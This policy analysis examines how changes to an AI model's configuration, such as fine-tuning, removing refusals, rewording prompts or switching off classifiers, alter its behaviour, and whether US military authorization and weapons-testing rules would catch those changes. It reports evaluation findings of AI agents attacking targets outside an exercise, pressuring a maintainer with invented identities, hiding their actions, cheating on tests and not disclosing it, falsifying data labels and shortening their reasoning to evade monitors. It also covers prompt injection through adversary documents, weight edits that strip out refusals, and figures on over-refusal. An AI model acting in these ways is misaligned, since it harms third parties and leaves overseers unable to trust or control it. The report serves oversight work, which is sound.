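Here *p* is the chance that an answer leads to harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is the harm done by refusing a harmless request. If *H* is a thousand times *C*, the safeguard should block an answer whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. If *C* is ten times larger because a mission depends on the answer, the threshold rises to about 1%. Vetting users also lowers *p*. Both are reasons for a military model to refuse less often than the public one.

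Refusals can also do damage that is hard to see in a test. An officer who cannot predict when a model will refuse may stop using it for urgent work. Another may reword the question more vaguely until the model answers, and get a worse answer as a result.

There is also a political argument that in a democracy, elected officials and the law, not a company's classifier, should decide how the armed forces fight. OpenAI concedes much of this in its principles, which hold that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than a small group of private actors.

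However, vetting addresses only the user's intentions, while *p* includes several other ways an answer could cause harm. A clearance lowers the risk of insider misuse but does not remove it, and people with clearances have leaked secrets. A rule that suits a small team of specialists may not suit everyone on a large network.

Intelligence analysts routinely read documents written by adversaries, who can hide instructions for an AI model in them, as CAISI did in its attack on ChatGPT Agent. A model trained to comply with almost anything may be more likely to obey those instructions. Access rules cannot solve this problem, because it remains even if every user is trustworthy.

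Models can also act in ways nobody asked for, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in Anthropic's tests. On a network where the model can run code and send messages, *H* increases as the tools become more useful. Retraining a model to refuse less may also change behaviour its trainers meant to leave alone.

Ordinary error is a fairly weak argument for refusals, because a model that confidently gives the wrong location for a building does not refuse, and no hacking filter would catch the mistake. Human review helps more if the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree with the model. OpenAI warns in its principles that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the capacity to assess it.

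One objection to the political argument is that "any lawful use" permits much that many voters might oppose. Warren notes that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons and that the department buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. This is a strong case for Congress to legislate, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to a developer, whose policy can change with its management or its need for revenue.

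The arguments for loosening safety settings apply mainly to refusals based on a request's subject. They give little reason to remove monitoring, access logs or a requirement that a person confirm a destructive command, since none of these stops an analyst from getting an answer about explosives. A contract could require the model to answer specified kinds of military question and leave the other safeguards in place. If the contract demanded only "minimal refusal rates", a developer could comply by removing protections that the Pentagon would have wanted to keep.

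## Experiments: how much a change of configuration alters behaviour

A developer might agree to supply the Pentagon with a model that refuses less. To find out what else changes, testers have to give the original and altered versions the same tasks and keep everything else the same. Few public experiments do this. Government testers usually run several models under one set of conditions, which helps a buyer choose between them but doesn't show what a particular setting does.

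### Fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. A contractor that trained a model on maintenance manuals could therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to. The early experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in current models.

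In 2025 researchers described an effect they called emergent misalignment. A model trained in a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may also start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. A tester who checked only the model's coding would miss this.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the effect varies. They found that it was broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model may do badly on some test questions and much better on others. A spot check with a handful of questions could easily miss the misalignment.

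They also tried to prevent the side effect by changing the model's learning schedule, but found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. More promisingly, the original model's internal activity while reading a test question could predict how well aligned its answer would be after the narrow training. If that holds for larger models, it could help evaluators decide which questions to ask again after fine-tuning.

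Experiments on emergent misalignment generally use deliberately bad training examples, which a military contractor would have no reason to choose. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong.

The only public test of ordinary military fine-tuning found almost no change in refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with a version that their company, EdgeRunner AI, had fine-tuned for military work. The original refused 97.0% of 221 military questions and the fine-tuned version refused 96.7%, a difference of less than one question.

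This null result comes from one small model and one training method. A second EdgeRunner model, built on a model from the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8% of the same questions. The paper gives no figure for the original Mistral model, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning reduced refusals or the original already refused less often.

Fine-tuning may also restore abilities that a developer tried to keep out of a model. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that the effect did not necessarily last through fine-tuning. Protein models are specialised biology tools, so the result may not apply to a chatbot.

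### Lowering refusals on military questions

EdgeRunner's main experiment is the best public evidence of what might be lost by meeting a request like the Pentagon's for "minimal refusal rates". US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse, so the refusal rates are much higher than a soldier would see in a normal day's work.

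FitzGerald and colleagues put the questions to 31 public models. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, which helps explain why the Pentagon might have wanted a different version. Refusals can also hinder cyber defence. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their guardrails interfered and it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

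The researchers then edited the weights of EdgeRunner's fine-tuned model to make it refuse less. Refusals fell from 96.7% to 29.0%, and the share of questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. They also made other versions, some more heavily edited, and ran each on ten tests of military knowledge and seven general tests.

| Version of the model | Military questions answered | Average change on military tests | Change on C-130 aircraft test | Change on cyber test | Average change on general tests | Change on test of common misconceptions |
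|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3.0% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Moderate edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −3.6% | −1.2% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| Heavier edit | 88.2% | −7.1% | −18.2% | −2.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| Near the highest answer rate | 93.1% | −14.3% | −24.0% | −4.0% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| Heaviest edit | 82.7% | −34.2% | −45.5% | −16.3% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

The changes are relative to the unedited model's scores, and the smallest may be noise. A large cut in refusals lowered scores only a little on average, but removing the last refusals lowered them much more. Past a certain point, the model became worse at its tasks and also answered fewer questions.

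The damage varied more between tests than the averages suggest. The moderately edited model lost 2% on the military tests but 13% on the test of common misconceptions. At a 93% answer rate, the cyber score fell by 4% and the score on questions about the C-130, a transport aircraft, fell by 24%. An official who retested only cyber skills would have seen little of this damage.

Users would have trouble noticing the damage. The researchers read cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited version got wrong, and found no major pattern in the errors. The edited model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

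A quick comparison of a model's outputs before and after editing can also mislead. The researchers tested a publicly available edited version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. On the prompts used for the edit, its outputs shifted by only 0.10 on a standard statistical measure, compared with 0.43 for EdgeRunner's moderately edited model. Yet Gemma's score on the general tests fell by 12.3%, while the score of EdgeRunner's model fell by 2.3%. On a set of very hard science questions, Gemma's score fell by 27.8%.

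All 221 questions were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The experiment cannot show whether the edited model still refused requests it should refuse, or had become more willing to follow instructions hidden in an enemy document. The answer rate also measures only how often the model was willing to answer, so wrong answers count too.

Researchers at EdgeRunner, which builds military models, conclude that the long-term solution is to design one from the ground up. The company would benefit if customers agreed. Its military tests are private, though any member of the US military can ask to audit them. The researchers want to remove only the refusals that obstruct a mission and keep many other safety behaviours, which is a narrower aim than "minimal refusal rates" might suggest.

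### A new system prompt

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the same models on the same tasks with one change to the instructions, which is the kind of comparison a military buyer needs. OpenAI gave four models deliberately tricky tasks in workplace software such as email and project management. The tasks had vague instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user before acting.

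| Model | Any unintended harmful outcome | Unauthorised transactions | Leaks of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% → 7.2% | 33.5% → 5.3% | 15.4% → 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% → 5.7% | 24.6% → 4.6% | 9.6% → 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% → 8.0% | 38.0% → 7.4% | 14.1% → 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% → 3.0% | 6.8% → 4.3% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

In each pair, the left figure is the rate without the policy and the right figure is the rate with it. Ordinary users get the policy by default. If a contractor wrote a new prompt for a military application and left the policy out, Sol's overall rate would more than double. Astra's would change little, and the policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks. So a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on the model's successor.

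Even a small change of wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour. UK AISI put Astra in a difficult simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

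Attacks fell thirtyfold without any change to the weights, but the two that remained show that a model can still disobey an instruction. A network with no outside connection would have stopped the same attacks regardless of the prompt, although a model on such a network could still attack other systems inside it.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found a similar effect on a much rarer behaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

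A prompt can also weaken monitoring. Like other reasoning models, Astra writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and a monitor can check this for signs of trouble. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra about such a monitor could make it shorten its written reasoning disproportionately, and it then occasionally evaded monitors that read only the reasoning. An administrator who mentioned monitoring in the system prompt to deter misuse by staff might therefore make the monitor less effective.

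UK AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a question changes how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. An intelligence analyst who asks a model to confirm a theory may get a different answer from one who asks an open question, even if both use the same configuration.

### Classifiers switched off

The most alarming results of 2026 come from tests without classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge the institute ran 122 times on seven models. The institute gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

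In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer caught and rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other models took none in their 44 runs. The 21% is a rough figure because the runs were not fully independent and most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

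UK AISI describes no runs with the classifiers on, so its figures compare models rather than settings. They can't show how many of the 19 actions a classifier would have stopped.

The same is true of the institute's later simulation of attacks on the software supply chain. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested the model with its cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). UK AISI noted that OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Measuring how well they do so would require a test with the safeguards on.

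The 29.2% is also much higher than the 12.0% in OpenAI's system card. The two figures may come from different sets of runs or different definitions of an attack, so neither is a reliable baseline for judging a later version of the model.

Besides the missing classifiers, the 122 runs were unusual because some prompts contained an error that led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Astra's later results suggest that clearer wording might have prevented many of the actions. It probably would not have prevented all of them, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

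Anthropic had a comparable problem in four incidents during its own cyber evaluations, all in environments from the same outside partner. The instructions described the configuration as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products. Anthropic later scanned its records for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

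The effect of classifiers on ordinary refusals is easier to estimate. In EdgeRunner's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6% of the military questions, refused 33.5% and returned a blank for 12.8%. The researchers think filters outside the model probably caused the blanks. Removing those filters would have raised the answer rate to 59.4% at most, and the trained refusals would have remained. Most of the 31 public models returned no blanks, so removing filters of this kind would have changed little for them.

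The classifiers that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5 also made almost no difference on general harmful requests. They caught nearly all browser exploits, but only after many turns. A classifier might therefore have eventually interrupted the attack on the open-source project, but perhaps not before the agent had contacted real people.

### When the test environment changes the ranking

Tests without classifiers can produce different rankings of which model is more dangerous. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. UK AISI's supply-chain simulation produced the opposite ranking, with Astra far ahead of Sol.

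OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face break-in and says it did not train Astra on traps designed to resemble it. It did train the model more generally not to cheat or take unauthorised actions. That training may have carried over better to OpenAI's trap than to a simulated internet with many possible targets. Whatever the reason, an official who had seen only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

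UK AISI also found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. Axios reported rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. When questioned later, the models often did not disclose what they had done. An officer who checks on an agent only by asking whether it stayed within its orders may therefore get an unreliable answer.

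Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. UK AISI has the opposite concern about its simulated attacks, that Astra may have attacked only when it thought the targets were fake. But UK AISI also notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

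### New versions, tools and computing budgets

Replacing a model with a newer one can alter behaviour more than changing any of these settings. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, with the safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 to $168, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

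The network had no human defenders, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The absolute results may therefore overstate what the models could do against a well-run organisation. They still show how quickly a capability finding can become outdated when a supplier updates its product, even if the new version has a similar name.

UK AISI did not vary the agent software in the Zero Energy test, though it said that better software, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. In 2026 it showed more directly that raising an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluation that stops early can therefore underestimate what the agent can do. The military might run an agent for days on a problem that a tester gave it only an hour to work on.

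There is less public evidence on tools. The 2024 biology test, in which tools improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results, used a model that is now old. In April 2026, UK AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed part of its own research platform. Despite UK AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. The experiment had no comparison group without the tools, but the result makes it more plausible that an agent on a classified network could piece together facts that nobody meant to give it.

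The amount of reasoning a model does before answering is also a setting, and changing it can affect behaviour as much as adding a tool. In EdgeRunner's test, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83.3% of the military questions in its reasoning version and 41.6% in its non-reasoning version. An administrator who turned reasoning off to get faster answers might halve the refusals without intending to change a safeguard. The figures come from one model family, and the test did not isolate the cause.

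### Compressed weights

Compression stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, so the model needs less memory and can run on smaller machines. This may appeal to the military, which cannot always use a large commercial data centre. Compression also changes the digital fingerprint of the weights.

The EdgeRunner experiment gives a rough indication that a compressed model can do a simple job well. The researchers used one to sort answers into refusals, deflections and the rest, and its labels matched those of two other models in about 99% of cases. But they did not run the uncompressed version for comparison. They also considered the task so simple that the choice of model did not matter, which makes the agreement poor evidence about harder work. Neither this experiment nor UK AISI's tests compare refusals or dangerous capabilities before and after compression, so an official could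 not use them to decide whether a finding made before compression still applied.

### Comparisons nobody has published for a classified network

Neither the Pentagon nor any developer has published an experiment that compares a commercial model with the version on a classified network. There are no public figures for how often the classified version refuses, how often it exceeds its orders, or how accurately it answers questions about intelligence documents. The most relevant results on refusals come from models with 12 billion to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models are likely to be. A larger model might lose less performance when someone modifies it to refuse less often, or the losses might appear in harder tasks that EdgeRunner did not test.

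The experiments also mostly change one thing at a time, while a military deployment may combine a new prompt, new tools, retrained refusals and no classifiers. The combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for example, might have helped a model trained to be cautious much more than one whose caution a contractor had removed. Nobody has published a test of that combination.

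OpenAI compared two of its models using the method closest to what the Pentagon would need. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff's work, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra produce that step again. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's. The same procedure could compare two configurations of one model, using records that never left the classified network.

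Testing on replayed tasks would still miss some of what happens in real use. A simulator replaced the real tools, and a model judge picked Astra's replayed version as the real one 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

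## US military rules on re-authorising and retesting changed systems

Only the Pentagon can compare two configurations of a model on its classified networks, so its own rules determine whether anyone does so after a change. Its cybersecurity rules govern permission to operate for every information system. Directive 3000.09 governs how the Pentagon tests and approves autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A language model that helps an analyst has to satisfy the cybersecurity rules but usually falls outside the weapons directive, so someone may change how the model behaves without having to test the result.

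### How a system gets an authorization to operate

The Pentagon's process follows NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-37, 2018). In Instruction 8510.01, DoD (2022) adopted NIST's publications as the authoritative guidelines for all its systems.

The system's owner first draws a boundary around everything the authorization will cover. For a language model this might include the servers, the weights, the classifiers and the software that connects them to users. Parts that belong to an authorized cloud provider can stay outside the boundary. The owner also rates how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (information leaks), integrity (someone alters it improperly) or availability (users cannot get at it).

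The ratings determine which controls the system needs. Controls are specific protections, such as access rules, activity logs and encryption. The owner selects them from a standard catalogue, puts them in place and describes them in a security plan. An assessor checks whether they work, and any known weakness goes into a plan with dates for fixing it.

The authorizing official then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This official must work for the government and have expertise in the technology. The catalogue entry for this decision, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, requires the official to authorize the system before it starts operating and to update the authorization at set intervals. No part of the department may run a system without a current authorization.

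After that, the owner keeps checking the controls and recording changes. If this continuous monitoring is good enough, the official can rely on it for an "ongoing" authorization instead of repeating the whole process on a fixed date.

Within this process, DoD can reuse earlier work to avoid repeating tests, a practice it calls reciprocity. Rise8, a government software contractor, explains that under what NIST calls an authorization to use, one organisation accepts the security package that another has already produced. CAISI's findings don't fit this arrangement, because CAISI does not authorize systems or produce such packages.

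### What counts as a significant change

NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". *Significant Changes*, from FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for civilian agencies, quotes this definition. NIST's examples include a new operating system or application, new hardware and changes to the security controls. Adding a core mission can also count, even if the technology stays the same.

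When a system changes significantly, its owner analyses the effect on security and reports it to the authorizing official, who may ask for a partial reassessment or a new authorization. The change doesn't automatically cancel the existing authorization. NIST advises assessors to retest only the affected controls and reuse earlier results for the rest.

Its companion guide, Special Publication 800-128, describes the routine procedure. The owner records an approved baseline. Anyone who wants to depart from it submits a request, someone analyses the security impact, and a designated person or board approves or rejects the change. After an approved change is tested and installed, the owner updates the baseline. Some parts of the military add their own requirements. For example, AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, requires staff to submit authorization and change packages for all classified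 systems through a central database.

In July 2025 DoD issued a guide to applying these rules to AI, confirming that AI systems need an assessment and an authorization like any other system (DoD, 2025). The guide lists updates to the training data, new models and changes in technical approach as examples of how an AI system may change while in use. A looser filter or a new system prompt could count as a change in technical approach, but an administrator might not think of it that way.

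The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though DoD wants organisations to use it in their annual reviews and, where feasible, when they update a system. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so two commands running the same model could treat the same change differently while both following the rules.

### The newer cybersecurity process

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its risk management framework. The new construct has five phases, from design to operations, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. Katie Arrington, who led the effort, had vowed to scrap the old process. But Georgianna Shea, a technologist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the replacement looked like "a rearranging of current processes under a new name".

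Later rules give her view some support because they still require formal authorization. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a software development instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 allows teams writing proprietary software to use only AI services that have gone through the department's cybersecurity approval process. Those services must also meet the requirements in the 2025 AI guide.

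The same instruction requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This is a useful precedent for tracking AI models, but the requirement covers only software development. A model's version number also wouldn't show whether its filter was on or off.

Better automation would help the Pentagon notice changes sooner, but automation alone would not make a change in the model's behaviour count as a change in security.

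### The same model with its filter switched off

Suppose a model on a classified network has a classifier that blocks questions about explosives, and an administrator switches the classifier off. The weights, servers, users and data have not changed since the official authorized the system. The main kinds of control would apply to this change as follows.

| Control | What it checks | Does it register the change? |
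|---|---|---|
| Baseline and inventory | Whether the system matches its recorded parts and settings | Yes, if the record includes the classifier and its setting |
| Change control | Whether someone reviewed and approved the change | Yes, if the classifier is part of the baseline |
| Activity logs | Who did what on the system | Yes, as an administrator's command, if the logs cover it |
| Output filtering | Whether the output matches what the owner expects | Yes, if the security plan counts the classifier as this control |
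| Integrity check on the weights | Whether the file has changed | No |
| Access rules and encryption | Who can reach the information | No |
| Vulnerability scanning | Known flaws in the software | No |

Whether anyone notices the change depends largely on what the owner recorded in the system's baseline months earlier. If the baseline lists only the model's name and version, the system still matches it after the change.

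Even if the change is recorded, the person analysing its security impact may well call it minor. For example, a cleared army engineer who gets an answer about explosives has not leaked a secret, tampered with data or taken the system offline. "Integrity" in this process means protection against improper alteration, so a wrong answer from an unaltered model does not violate it.

If the classifier also catches malicious instructions hidden in documents, switching it off should count as a significant change. An agent that obeys such instructions could send out or delete data, which is a security problem. Switching off that protection would therefore modify a security control, which NIST lists as an example of a significant change. Whether switching off the classifier is a minor or significant change thus depends on why the owner installed it.

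The file check is a particularly poor guide to behaviour. It would flag the military fine-tuning that barely changed the refusal rate of EdgeRunner's model, but would miss the reworded prompt that cut GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks thirtyfold in UK AISI's exercise.

Pentagon officials have long known that cybersecurity covers only some of the concerns about AI. David McKeown, then one of the department's senior cybersecurity officials, told Federal News Network that many of these concerns "are not cybersecurity" and need a higher-level framework. In its 2025 guide, DoD sets no expectations for AI systems' performance and refers readers to a separate toolkit on responsible AI. Instruction 8510.01 leaves functionality testing to another instruction.

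An authorizing official can still take the AI's behaviour into account, because the 2025 guide allows decisions to draw on test results, the system's mission and the actions the AI performs. A cautious official could refuse to authorize the looser configuration until someone had tested it, but only if the official knew about the filter and thought it important.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a modification

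DoD's weapons directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals much more directly with behaviour. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

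The testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons too. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states, which are variables or sets of variables that describe the system's status. Each new or revised state gets its own tests if the Pentagon's director of operational testing requires them. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

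If the model in the earlier example were part of a weapon, the filter's setting would presumably be one of the variables describing its operating state, so switching the filter off would create a new state to test, even if this did not affect information security. The filter might also be a critical safety feature. In practice, much would depend on the director's office, which the Pentagon has cut in half.

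The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore probably excludes models that summarise intercepted messages, draft campaign plans or carry out cyberattacks.

The directive can therefore treat two systems that do the same job differently. Its testing rules cover software that identifies and prioritises targets for an operator if it is inside a weapon, but may not cover a chatbot that ranks the same targets on an analyst's screen. An officer could then choose a target from the chatbot's list and strike it with a thoroughly tested weapon, even though nobody had retested the chatbot since its last change.

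It is unclear how the rules apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The question is becoming more pressing. In April 2026 the military approved a revised targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

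There is a reasonable argument for leaving analytical tools out. When a person makes every decision, they can reject bad advice, and the department doesn't test every map or spreadsheet as though it were a weapon. A defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But an officer can be responsible for a decision without knowing how often the model is wrong, and an officer who learned to trust one configuration has no particular reason to become more careful after an unannounced change.

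The official also said that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. The 2023 text is less strict than that. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose targets without an operator.

### The 2026 presidential memorandum

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. A week later, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put service members and allies at risk, and asked how the department would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive had become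 public by early December.

The memorandum also almost certainly ended the Biden administration's national security framework for AI, which prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions and monitor them afterwards. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. The new memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", but does not name the framework. A contractor or official should therefore not cite the framework as a current testing requirement.

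*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights and privacy. This is fair criticism of the memorandum itself, but it also orders agencies to write more detailed rules, including a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. The methods must cover "conformity verification and sustainment" of high-security AI systems, which might include checking that a system still matches the version testers examined. Outsiders may never see the methods, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

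One of its policies requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might tamper with a model, but it does little about changes the Pentagon wants. If a command asks a developer to switch off a filter, the government already knows about the change and has approved it.

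### What Congress has required

Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team on AI model assessment and oversight. The team must develop a common framework for assessing the models the department uses. The framework could fill the gap left by the cybersecurity process if it covers a model's safeguards and prompts. A framework that covered only named models would have the same weakness as a baseline that lists only a version number.

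The act for fiscal 2027 was not yet final in October 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the power to conduct operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision was only in the Senate bill. It could give autonomous weapons more dedicated testers but, judging by its subject, would add little testing for a chatbot that helps with analysis.

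### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It applies throughout a system's life and makes designated senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk.

The ministry's AI rules would therefore apply to a British analyst's chatbot even if it had no connection to weapons, while the American directive's detailed testing rules for new operating states would not apply to a similar US chatbot. The British approach is broader but relies on people judging the risk correctly, so a project team that thought a filter unimportant might leave a change to it untested.

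### Accrediting a model for a specific use

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon agency that analyses satellite imagery, proposes accrediting each AI model only for a particular mission instead of judging models in general. Under the proposal, published in The Cipher Brief as *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, developers and the Pentagon would design tests together and score a model's accuracy under the conditions of that mission. General models might coordinate the work, while narrower tools that have passed tests for each function carry it out.

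This would give the officer on the classified network evidence that CAISI's reviews leave out. It also agrees with the AI principles that DoD adopted in 2020 and repeats in Directive 3000.09. Under those principles, AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, and testing should continue within those uses throughout a system's life.

The former official's claim that high-performing AI is the safest AI is less convincing. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often in UK AISI's supply-chain simulation. An accreditation that measured only accuracy would not detect this higher attack rate.

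Another contributor to The Cipher Brief wants organisations to keep an inventory of their AI uses and test each with poisoned documents, misused tools and invented citations. The contributor also recommends setting thresholds in advance for pausing, restricting or removing a tool. Thresholds would help with unreported changes, because a rise in errors could lead to action even if the baseline looked the same.

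The main objection to all this testing is that the military cannot wait for it. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slow adoption and calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". Hegseth's strategy aims to deploy models within 30 days of their public release. People can also die if a better model arrives six months late and the old one gives worse warnings in the meantime.

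Good evidence does take work. Suppose that officials want 95% confidence that a model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of tasks. Even if it makes none in the test, they need *n* tasks such that:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires about 300 tasks, each representative of the mission and with an answer that experts have agreed on. If the department had 20 important uses and three suppliers that each updated their model four times a year, it would need 240 accreditations a year.

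But most of the effort goes into writing the tasks, which the department would do only once for each use, apart from occasional revisions. It could run the same 20 sets of tasks on every update, although people would still have to mark some of the answers. The objection about speed is therefore much stronger for a new use than for a new configuration in an established use. It also doesn't apply to every agent on GenAI.mil, since few people would want formal accreditation for a tool that drafts routine emails.

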